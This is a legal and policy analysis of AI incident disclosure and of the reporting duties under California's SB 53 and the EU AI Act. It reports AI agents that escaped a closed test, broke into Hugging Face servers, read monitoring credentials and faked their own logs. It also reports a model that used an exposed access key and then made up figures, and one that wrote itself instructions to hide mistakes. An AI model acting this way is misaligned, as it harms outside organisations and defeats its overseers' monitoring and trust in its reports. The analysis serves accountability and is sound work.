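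The method can't distinguish a company that broke a promise from one that kept it and published no evidence. This matters most for security, where a company has good reasons to be discreet. The promises also covered matters such as testing, security and sharing information about risks, but did not include a duty to disclose incidents. Still, OpenAI, which ranked first for its public record of keeping its promises, was behind the wiki, RubyGems and Medicare incidents a year later. A high score for publishing policies and documents evidently doesn't guarantee prompt disclosure when something goes wrong.

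In the other count, researchers matched 307 AI incidents to 21 listed companies and found only four of the incidents, or about 1.3%, identified in the companies' securities filings. This suggests that securities filings are currently a poor place to look for AI incidents. Companies generally have to tell investors about what is material to the business, and most AI incidents at a large technology company would not be. The study could also include only incidents that were already known, so the figure measures how often companies repeat bad news to investors, not how often they hide it. The figure is also of little use for judging a developer like Anthropic, which filed for its planned public offering only in October 2026.

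### What the record cannot count

Developers disclosed first in three of the eight cases in the table, and all three were Anthropic's. That share depends heavily on which incidents are counted. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) describes six further incidents that OpenAI published voluntarily on 16 September. In one, an internal model looking for earnings figures found and used someone's exposed access key, then made the figures up when it still couldn't find them. In another, a model in training wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes. Adding these six and OpenAI's case from the Irregular tests raises the share from 38% to 67% (ten of 15) without any change in how developers behaved.

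The six incidents belong in the count because outsiders would have struggled to learn about any of them. They were also mostly easy to admit, because they took place in training runs or with unreleased models, no victim came forward, and OpenAI was already under pressure from the wiki affair when it published them.

The larger difficulty is that some incidents may be missing from every list, because an incident enters the record only if a developer discloses it or somebody else finds it. The true rate of voluntary disclosure in 2026 would be ten out of 15, or 67%, if there were no hidden incidents, but ten out of 30, or 33%, if developers knew about another 15 and kept quiet. Nothing in the published record distinguishes between these cases. The incidents that outsiders found had left public traces, such as posts on a wiki or activity in a software registry, so any that remain hidden are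 probably of a different kind, and the visible ones may be a poor guide to them.

It is fairer to compare developers by what they did when they knew something the public did not than by their totals. Anthropic published all three times, within 11 days in the cases with known dates. OpenAI voluntarily, though late, told Services Australia about a break-in the agency had not noticed, and it published the Irregular case within a week. If Reuters is right, OpenAI also knew about the wiki incident for weeks without disclosing it. Google did not publish until a newspaper asked.

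Some developers therefore do disclose incidents without compulsion some of the time, and in several of these cases they could easily have stayed silent. But disclosure is far too inconsistent for victims to rely on. When the same fault appeared in the same tests, two companies published within days and another took seven weeks. The good examples also come from an unusual period, from late July onwards, when developers knew that regulators, reporters and independent researchers were searching for the next incident. Some may have preferred to publish before somebody else did.

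A better answer would require a review like the US inspector general's hospital reviews, which looked for harm independently of the hospitals' own reports. No independent reviewer has done this with a sample of an AI developer's logs. The closest equivalent is Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, but the company itself chose what to look for, ran the search and decided what counted.

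## Whether a voluntary commitment can be enforced

A company does not break US law simply by breaking a public promise. Anyone who wants to enforce the promise must also show, for example, that it misled customers or investors, that it was part of a contract, or that a statute required the company to follow its own published plan. All of these arguments depend on the promise's wording, and several of the best-known AI commitments contain no promise to tell outsiders about an incident.

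### What developers have promised

OpenAI made the most specific promise, in the framework for disclosing misalignment that it published on 16 September 2026. Any employee may flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams review and assign to one of three tracks (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*). OpenAI promises to publish cases that are "ready for disclosure" within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Cases that need a larger investigation take longer and have no stated deadline. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but it can withhold details for security, legal or responsible-disclosure reasons. Employees who want a case published but are overruled can take it to senior leadership.

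The six-day period apparently starts only once OpenAI's reviewers have decided that a case is ready, so a slow review would not breach it. Complex cases involving third parties go on the slowest track, although outsiders have the most need to know about them. The Medicare break-in would probably have been on that track. The short deadlines suit simpler cases, like the six that OpenAI published with the framework. OpenAI promises to publish cases, which is different from warning the victim.

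Other developers had promised less when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reviewed their policies in late 2025. It found no serious-incident reporting framework at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or, at that time, OpenAI. Two of the five had promised to tell governments about dangerous models. Anthropic wrote that it "will notify" a relevant US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the second of its safety levels. Google DeepMind wrote that it would "aim to share" relevant information with appropriate authorities if a model reached a critical level of capability and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Both promises concern what a model can do, so a developer could keep either one without reporting an incident.

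The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no commitment to report incidents either. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three. Nothing obliges the board to pass on what it learns. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as telling companies to police themselves. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including one at the end of the month for hiring outside auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), but the accord remains nonbinding.

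Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but The Next Web reported that month that the text sets no deadlines. The federal practices of October are only guidance, so they contain no promise by developers.

### The task force's demand

In October the White House task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The demand is probably not legally binding, because the published accounts name no statute behind it. The task force formally adopted its charter a few days later (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*), but a charter organises a task force's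 own work and can't create duties for private companies.

In the steel seizure case of 1952, the Supreme Court held that a president's orders to private companies need a basis in the Constitution or an act of Congress. The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, may provide one. President Biden used it in 2023 to require AI developers to report on their training runs and safety tests, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Trump could try to use the same law to require incident reports. Unless he does, or Congress acts, a developer that ignores the demand risks angering the administration and perhaps losing government contracts, but it faces no legal penalty for not reporting.

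By November the task force was offering leniency. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) relays a Washington think tank's summary, which says the task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that report cybersecurity incidents voluntarily and in good faith. According to the summary, the proposal was for companies hit by AI-driven attacks. *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, describes the same meeting as an offer to AI developers and a reversal of the October threats. Only the second version would extend leniency to a developer whose own agents had caused the incident.

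### A missed deadline

Suppose a large developer states on its website, "We will publish every incident that is ready for disclosure within six business days." One of its internal agents gets into the server of a small online shop and copies some files. The shop doesn't notice. On Monday 2 November 2026 the developer's reviewers classify the incident as ready for disclosure, which makes the deadline Tuesday 10 November. The developer publishes nothing and doesn't tell the shop, but leaves the statement on its website. On 20 November a hospital renews its subscription to the developer's chatbot and an investment fund buys some of the developer's shares. In January a newspaper learns of the incident.

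Merken and Scarcella (2026) conclude in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a US developer may have no clear obligation to disclose alarming behaviour when there is no data breach, investor impact, consumer harm or sector-specific rule. If nobody died, no sensitive personal data leaked and no incident-reporting statute applied, a developer that fails to report such behaviour has broken only its promise to do so.

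### Deceptive-practice law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive practices. Under its long-standing policy, it must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and was material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive or that anyone lost money. Merken and Scarcella think the FTC could use this power against a company that conceals known dangers in its AI systems or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards.

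The FTC has enforced voluntary commitments in this way before. In 2012 Google agreed to pay $22.5 million over what it had told users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. One charge was that Google had misrepresented how far it followed the advertising industry's voluntary code. No law required Google to follow the code, but it could be liable for falsely telling people that it did.

In the example, the sentence about six business days is an express claim, which the FTC presumes to be material. After 10 November, the website described a practice that the developer was not following. The developer has two reasonable defenses. The first is that one missed deadline may be a lapse rather than a lie, so the FTC would want emails showing a decision to stay silent, or a series of missed deadlines. The second is that few people choose a chatbot by its incident-reporting timetable, but a hospital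 might, so the November renewal is useful evidence. OpenAI has described the general public as one of the audiences for its findings on misalignment, so a developer in its position could hardly argue that it was addressing only researchers.

The remedy for a first offence is weak. The FTC usually obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, that forbids the company to repeat the deception and may require it to keep records. It generally can't fine a company until the company breaks such an order. Google was fined in 2012 because it had broken an order from the year before. Only the FTC can bring this kind of case, so the shop and the hospital would depend on it to act. 金融界 reports that, days after the White House accord, the FTC signalled legal action against AI companies over product safety, but the later push for leniency suggests that it may be less willing to act.

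State attorneys general can act without the FTC's permission because every state has its own law against deceptive practices. Many of these laws allow fines for a first offence. In California the maximum is generally $2,500 for each violation, which can add up when a statement reaches many consumers. California also has an especially relevant precedent in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). The state's supreme court held that Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, so the law on false advertising applied to them even though they didn't describe its products. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. Marc Kasky, the activist who sued, had not claimed any loss of his own. California voters have since barred such suits by private plaintiffs who haven't lost money or property, so the hospital would need to show that it paid for something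 it would otherwise not have bought.

### Securities fraud

Investors, by contrast, complain that they paid too much for their shares. The main US rule against securities fraud covers false statements and half-truths, which mislead because of what they leave out. A private investor must prove that the misleading point was material, that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, that the investor relied on the statement when trading, and that the truth caused a loss when it came out. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, can sue without proving reliance or loss and can seek fines.

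The Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that investors can't sue under this rule over a pure omission, meaning silence alone. But because of the developer's promise, a fund manager who read its website on 20 November would reasonably have concluded that no incident had been ready for disclosure for more than six business days. The developer knew that this was false. A precise promise therefore gives investors an argument they would not have had without it.

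Google's parent company, Alphabet, faced a similar claim. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed users' private profile data. Google didn't announce this, and Alphabet told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. *The Wall Street Journal* reported the flaw that October, and Alphabet's share price fell. A federal appeals court allowed the shareholders' main claims to proceed in 2021, and Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million.

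The fund in the example has a harder case, because a break-in at one small shop would probably not change the value of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The fund's case is stronger if the newspaper also reveals that the developer had been missing its deadlines for months, since investors may care more about repeated failures to report than about the incident. The rule also covers private companies. The SEC used it in 2018 against Theranos, a blood-testing start-up that had never listed its shares. It could therefore apply to OpenAI, which Basu reports was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors in late September 2026.

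A public offering adds to a company's legal risk. If its registration statement contains a material falsehood, people who bought shares in the offering can generally recover from the company without proving that it meant to mislead them. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A warning that broad does little to protect a company that describes something as a future possibility when it knows it has already happened, which was the central allegation in the complaint against Alphabet.

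### Contracts and reliance

A contract is the most direct way to make a promise enforceable, but a statement on a web page is seldom a contract. After the attacks of September 2001, Northwest Airlines gave passengers' records to NASA for research despite a privacy policy on its website. A federal court in Minnesota dismissed the passengers' contract claim in 2004. It treated the policy as a general statement rather than an offer, and noted that the passengers had not claimed to have read it. A contract claim by the hospital would probably fail too if its subscription agreement didn't mention the framework, and the shop had no agreement with the developer.

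A cloud host, an outside tester or a large customer could write the promise into its contract with the developer, requiring the developer to report any incident of a defined kind within a fixed number of days. If the developer failed to report one, the other party could claim its losses and perhaps terminate the contract. Termination may be the more useful threat, because losses from late notice are hard to prove. Incident clauses in business software contracts usually cover the customer's own data, so the hospital's existing clause would be unlikely to cover a break-in at another organization.

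Government contracts are easier to enforce. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly bills the government while hiding a breach of contract can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that the breach must be material to the government's decision to pay. An employee can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. In 2022 the rocket maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a claim by its former head of cyber security that it had misrepresented its compliance with security rules in federal contracts. A contract clause would do more than another statement to make the White House's October demand binding on companies that sell to the government.

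Courts will sometimes enforce a promise even without a contract, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. The maker should have expected people to act on the promise, someone must have acted on it, and enforcing it must be the only way to avoid injustice. The court can limit the remedy to what justice requires, which is often what the person lost by relying on the promise. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman asked Yahoo to remove fake profiles of her that her former boyfriend had posted. A Yahoo executive told her personally that the company would deal with it, but the profiles stayed up. A federal appeals court let her claim on that promise proceed. But it said that a general policy of monitoring would not have been enough, and that Yahoo could easily avoid liability by disclaiming any intention to be bound.

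The shop had never heard of the developer's framework, so it can't have relied on it. An outside tester would have a stronger case if the developer had told it directly that it could count on hearing within six days, and the tester had put off its own security checks as a result. People harmed by an incident are often the least likely to have read the promise, and so the least able to claim that they relied on it.

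### Promises that a statute makes binding

A legislature can avoid most of these difficulties by requiring companies to follow the commitments they publish. California's SB 53 does this by requiring large frontier developers to write, publish, and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The developer decides most of the content, but it violates the law if it fails to comply with what it published. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

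If the developer in the example had put its six-day commitment in this document, the Attorney General would have a simple case. The state would have to show only that the document contained the commitment and that the developer had not published by 10 November. It would not have to show that a consumer was misled, that an investor lost money or that a contract existed. A million dollars is a small sum for a frontier developer, but a lawsuit would also make the internal record public.

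Enforcement therefore depends mainly on which document contains the promise. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. The reporting passage in that document is much looser than the September announcement and contains no six-day or 12-day period. After an incident, OpenAI undertakes to analyse whether any law requires a report, and whether other outreach "is advisable, including under any voluntary commitments". It will then notify the authorities of reportable incidents within the required deadlines.

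This wording probably makes only the duty to consider the September promises enforceable under SB 53, though an Attorney General might argue that it covers the promises themselves. OpenAI would have broken its statutory framework if it never considered whether its voluntary commitments called for disclosure, but not if it considered the question and decided that disclosure was inadvisable. SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

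The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI differs because the law already requires reporting. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, whether or not they sign the code. Signing gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies, while providers that don't sign must do so by other adequate means. According to the Future of Life Institute, signatories promise to give the authorities a timeline, the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause, and to keep the records for at least five years.

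Breaking the code is not in itself an offence, but a signatory that misses the code's deadline loses its easiest defence, and the AI Office can ask it to explain why the delay wasn't undue. Following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance either. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it must take commitments made under a code into account when it sets the amount. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

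In the example, the AI Office would decide whether the break-in was a serious incident under the Act, regardless of the developer's own six-day commitment. If it was, the code's reporting period would have started when the developer became aware of the incident, which may have been well before its reviewers chose a track. If it wasn't, the Office could not penalize the developer for its silence. The Office's investigation into the Hugging Face report could clarify which break-ins count as serious incidents. In September OpenAI said that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had already signed up to one as a full signatory of the code.

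### "We will", "we aim to" and "at our discretion"

Wording a commitment as an aim can change most of these results. "We aim to publish within six business days" describes the developer's intentions, so it is false only if the developer had no such aim or had set up nothing that would let it meet the aim. Courts are reluctant to punish companies for falling short of an ideal. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after breaking the company's code of ethics, and shareholders sued over the company's praise for that code. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because such codes are inherently aspirational.

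The wording "We may publish incidents at our discretion" is weaker still. Contract law does not treat a statement as a promise if it leaves the company free to do nothing. A court may require a company to use a contractual discretion in good faith, but that gives an outsider little basis for a claim. The table shows how each of the three wordings applies to the missed deadline in the example.

| Route | "We will publish within six business days" | "We aim to publish within six business days" | "We may publish, at our discretion" |
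| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FTC or a state attorney general | Plausible, and stronger if the silence was deliberate or repeated | Possible if internal records show that the developer wasn't trying | Very weak |
| Securities fraud | Possible if the silence mattered to the share price | Weak, unless the developer had already abandoned the aim | Very weak without some other misleading statement |
| Contract, if the sentence is in one | Strong, though losses may be small | At most a duty to make an effort | Close to nothing |
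| Reliance on the promise | Only for someone who knew of it and acted on it | Weak | None |
| SB 53, if the sentence is in the statutory framework | Strong | The state has to prove that the developer made no real attempt | Nothing to breach |
| EU AI Act | The developer's wording makes no difference | The developer's wording makes no difference | The developer's wording makes no difference |

Google DeepMind's 2025 promise belongs in the middle column. The company said it would "aim to share" information, but only "relevant" information, with "appropriate" authorities, and only where sharing would help the safety of frontier AI. Each qualification lets the company make a judgement that an outsider would struggle to dispute. Anthropic's promise that it "will notify" is firmer because an official could check whether a notice arrived, but Anthropic decides whether a model needs the stronger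 protections that trigger the promise.

OpenAI's September framework mixes the two kinds. The six-day and 12-day periods are firm, but OpenAI chooses the track, and the slowest track has no deadline. The developer in the example is vulnerable to claims largely because its reviewers wrote "ready for disclosure" on the file. If they had written "larger investigation", almost every claim in the first column would have been weaker. OpenAI could keep its flexibility and give outsiders something to check by adopting a rule that a case moves to publication after, say, 30 days unless a named executive signs a reason for the delay.

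### Pressure without a court

Most promises that companies keep are never taken to court. Embarrassment can be enough, as it was for OpenAI after the wiki affair, but only once people know about the incident. In the example, nobody outside the company knew until January.

Staff do know when a reporting deadline is missed, and OpenAI's framework gives them a route to senior leadership. The company's *Raising Concerns Policy* also counts intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct that staff can report. An employee who saw colleagues let the deadline pass on purpose could report it as a breach of company rules without showing that it was illegal. But the complaint would go to the people who may have made the decision. According to Basu, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the White House accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before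 the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Investors have a lot of power over AI developers but have shown little sign of using it to enforce incident disclosure. OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion in the same month as the wiki, RubyGems and Medicare revelations. This is only weak evidence that investors are indifferent, since they may have asked hard questions in private. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said the company would delay its public offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that safety failures have some effect on when it can raise money and from whom.

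Large customers can threaten to leave, but only if they learn of the incident and have a better alternative. For a hospital leaving OpenAI over the Medicare portal in 2026, the obvious alternatives were Anthropic and Google, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems. Customers would probably have more success asking for a notification clause when they renew their contracts.

Fellow signatories are well placed to notice a broken promise because they know the technology, and those of the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly. But they also have reasons to keep quiet, since each may need the same leniency later and the accord has no procedure for complaints or expulsion. The outside auditors that the companies are due to hire by the end of December may be more useful. An auditor could compare when a developer learned of an incident with when it first told anyone.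 Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to the company's own board, so the check would be much stronger if the auditor also had to publish the number of missed deadlines.

### Whether enforcement would shrink the promises

If any firm promise could lead to a lawsuit, lawyers will advise companies to make fewer of them. The developer in the example would have been safer with no framework, and much safer with "we aim to". OpenAI's documents are consistent with this worry. The company describes its statutory framework as designed to meet baseline legal requirements, and uses a separate Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. It gives other reasons for the split, such as different definitions of catastrophic risk, but the effect is that the more ambitious promises are in the document that SB 53 reaches less directly. Companies could also limit their exposure with a disclaimer,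 since the court in *Barnes* remarked that Yahoo need only disclaim any intention to be bound.

Since 2004, California privacy law has required commercial websites that collect personal information to post a privacy policy and follow it. Because companies could not stop publishing policies, many wrote long and heavily qualified ones instead. AI developers could easily do something similar with their frameworks.

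The lost promises may mostly be ones that nobody could count on. If a developer withdraws a six-day deadline as soon as someone might enforce it, the deadline was worth little to a victim, and customers, regulators and journalists learn something from the withdrawal. But outsiders would still lose real disclosures if a company stopped trying to meet a deadline that it sincerely meant to keep and usually did, because it was unwilling to face a lawsuit each time it took eight days instead of six.

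Enforcers can reduce that loss by choosing which cases to bring. A developer that misses a deadline by two days and admits it has done little harm, while one that knows the deadline has passed, says nothing and leaves the promise on its website has misled people. SB 53 makes roughly this distinction for a developer's statements about its compliance, by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith, but not for the failure to comply. If an Attorney General published a policy of suing only over knowing or repeated silence, a careful developer would have much less reason to weaken the wording of its commitment.

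Even if a voluntary commitment can be enforced, developers are free to promise very little, and only a legislature can set a minimum for what they must promise. SB 53 comes close by making developers describe how they respond to critical safety incidents, but OpenAI's passage on "advisable" outreach shows how little such a description can commit a company to. A statutory deadline for telling the affected party would remove the developer's choice over whether to do so, and the voluntary framework could then cover the incidents that the statute leaves out.

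## Whether the reporting laws cover the incidents that have happened

Most of the AI incidents of 2026 probably fell outside every AI incident-reporting law in force at the time. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI. California's law took effect in January 2026, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, too late to cover the 2026 incidents. The reporting duties in the Californian and European laws only require developers to tell a public authority, not the business whose systems their agents entered.

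### The state laws

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
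4. A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be (1) giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, (2) acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, or (3) evading the control of its developer or user.

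These thresholds have some odd results. A developer would have to report losing control of a model if one person broke an arm as a result. If the model instead destroyed $900 million of data and hurt nobody, none of the three triggers that require harm would apply.

A Californian developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The 15-day report needs only the four short items described earlier. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal that also takes reports from the public, so Hugging Face could have filed one itself, but Cal OES is required to review only developers' reports.

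According to Arnold and Llerena, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident but give developers 72 hours to report one instead of 15 days. New York's law also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

California officials might also learn about internal failures from risk summaries. Large frontier developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months. A summary could mention the events of July, but it is about risk in general and needn't say who was affected or when. From 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. If developers rarely think an incident qualifies, the first report may contain very little.

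### The European rules

The EU AI Act has a lower bar for harm. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

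There is no minimum number of victims and no sum of money, but the Act doesn't say how much harm is "serious" either.

Article 55 of the Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the legal category for the most capable ones. They must document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. The compliance guide Agent Liability EU notes that an incident involving personal data may require a separate report under data protection law.

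The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, turns "without undue delay" into deadlines that depend on the harm.

| What the model was involved in | First report due within |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, such as a cyberattack or the copying of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

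The period begins when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The signatory must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of doing so. A break-in probably has a shorter deadline than a death because an attack may still be spreading, while it can take some time to establish that a model contributed to a death.

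When signatories report a serious incident, the code asks them to include data on related near misses. But it doesn't require them to report a near miss on its own.

### The Hugging Face incident, element by element

The table applies each part of the two definitions to the July 2026 break-in. To meet the state definition, an incident must satisfy one of the first three rows or all of the next four.

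| Law | Element | What happened | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States | Access to a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | Agents took code and internal data, and nobody was hurt | No |
| States | Harm from a catastrophic risk | The damage was nowhere near $1 billion | No |
| States | Loss of control, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt | No |
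| States | The model deceived its developer | Agents faked parts of their own activity logs | Probably |
| States | It did so to subvert controls or monitoring | Agents got out of a closed test environment and took over an internal service | Probably |
| States | Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | The test measured hacking, not deception of OpenAI | Arguably |
| States | Materially increased catastrophic risk | About 700 agents joined an attack nobody had ordered, with limited damage | Disputed |
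| EU | A model that the Act covers | Mostly a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, partly GPT-5.6 Sol | Disputed |
| EU | Death or serious harm to health | None | No |
| EU | Irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Hugging Face contained the intrusion | Very unlikely |
| EU | Breach of fundamental-rights obligations | This depends on whether the stolen data included personal data | Unclear |
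| EU | Serious harm to property or the environment | Agents ran code on 41 servers and copied private repositories | Arguable |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | Agents broke into another company's production systems | Very probably |

California officials said in August that the incident didn't meet the state's reporting threshold. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. That is true, but it doesn't explain which of the law's requirements the incident failed to meet.

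In July, Arnold and Llerena examined each part of the deception trigger and found it uncertain whether any of them was met. They thought the agents might have been deceptive, because the agents bypassed restrictions and tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen answers. On another reading, the agents simply used every means available. The outside investigators' finding about faked logs has since made deception considerably more plausible.

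Arnold and Llerena thought the requirement of increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest to satisfy. They argued that autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but that most improvements in capability do too. They also thought a break-in with little financial harm and no injuries fell far short of the mass casualties the statute is meant to address.

The point about capability is good, because the word "materially" would have no effect if every improvement counted. The point about harm is weaker, because the deception trigger requires only a demonstration of greater risk, not any harm. The statute lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control among the routes to catastrophe, and OpenAI's agents did both on a small scale.

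They also did it quickly, with much of the activity at Hugging Face taking place within 13 hours (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). Inside OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert. Their access to those credentials is some evidence that similar models would be hard to control when more is at stake. The argument that California's law applied is therefore stronger than it was in July, but a court could still rule either way.

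Cal OES doesn't make the final decision, because only the state's Attorney General can sue over a missed report. Mission Local notes that the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack. If he decides that the incident qualified and that OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, a report was due by 4 August. OpenAI's blog post of 21 July would not be a defence, since the statute requires a report to Cal OES and makes no exception for incidents that are already public.

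State Senator Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047, the earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, would have covered the incident. This is plausible because the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's controls, neither of which required an injury. But an incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could have made much the same argument about risk as they can under SB 53.

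### Does the EU's duty reach models in testing?

Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable in the EU but that future incidents may not be. Much depends on whether the Act applies to a model that its developer is still testing.

虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, sets out the argument from the Act's definitions that the reporting duty doesn't apply to unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is someone who places such a model on the market under its own name or trademark, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. So a developer that has never offered a model to anyone is arguably not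 its "provider" under Article 55 and has no duty to report what the model does. The Act also generally excludes research, testing and development before release.

The exemption matters for what happened in July because most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers think the exemption excludes testing from the Act.

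One of at least three replies is that some of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not a research-only model. The exemption no longer covers a model once its developer has put it on the EU market, even if the developer later runs more tests on it. Luck may matter here, because if OpenAI had run the same test with only the research model, Hugging Face would have suffered much the same break-in, but the case for a duty to report it would have been much weaker.

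Another reply relies on the Act's preamble, which says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also say that a model's life begins with its main training run, and they count later development by the same provider as part of the same model. If a research model and a commercial product come from one training run, the AI Office could therefore treat an incident with the research model as an incident with the product. Neither the preamble nor the guidelines would bind a court. This still seems the best argument for covering internal models, though it works only where there is a related product on the market.

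The third reply looks weak. It is that the exclusion for testing doesn't extend to "testing in real world conditions", and that Hugging Face's servers were real-world systems. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, for its intended purpose, and OpenAI had planned a closed test.

The state laws can cover an unreleased model, but only after an injury, a catastrophe or a dangerous deception. California defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it, whether or not anyone has released it, and its reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that Illinois's law expressly covers development, although the main disclosure duties in the state laws still apply when a developer deploys a model. The EU's law would apply to much smaller harms but may not apply to the models most likely to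 cause them.

### RubyGems, the wiki and the rest

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office but not the episodes involving RubyGems or the German wiki. Euractiv presents the failure to report the RubyGems episode as a breach of EU rules, but acknowledges that the law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it has to be reported. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI.

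The legal position on RubyGems depends on disputed facts. If OpenAI's account is right, there was no serious incident. If the researchers are right that agents tried to exploit a security flaw, it matters whether the attempt worked. The Act covers incidents that lead to harm, and a failed attack on a software registry is more naturally a near miss. A successful attack would probably have been a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, because programmers worldwide install software from the registry.

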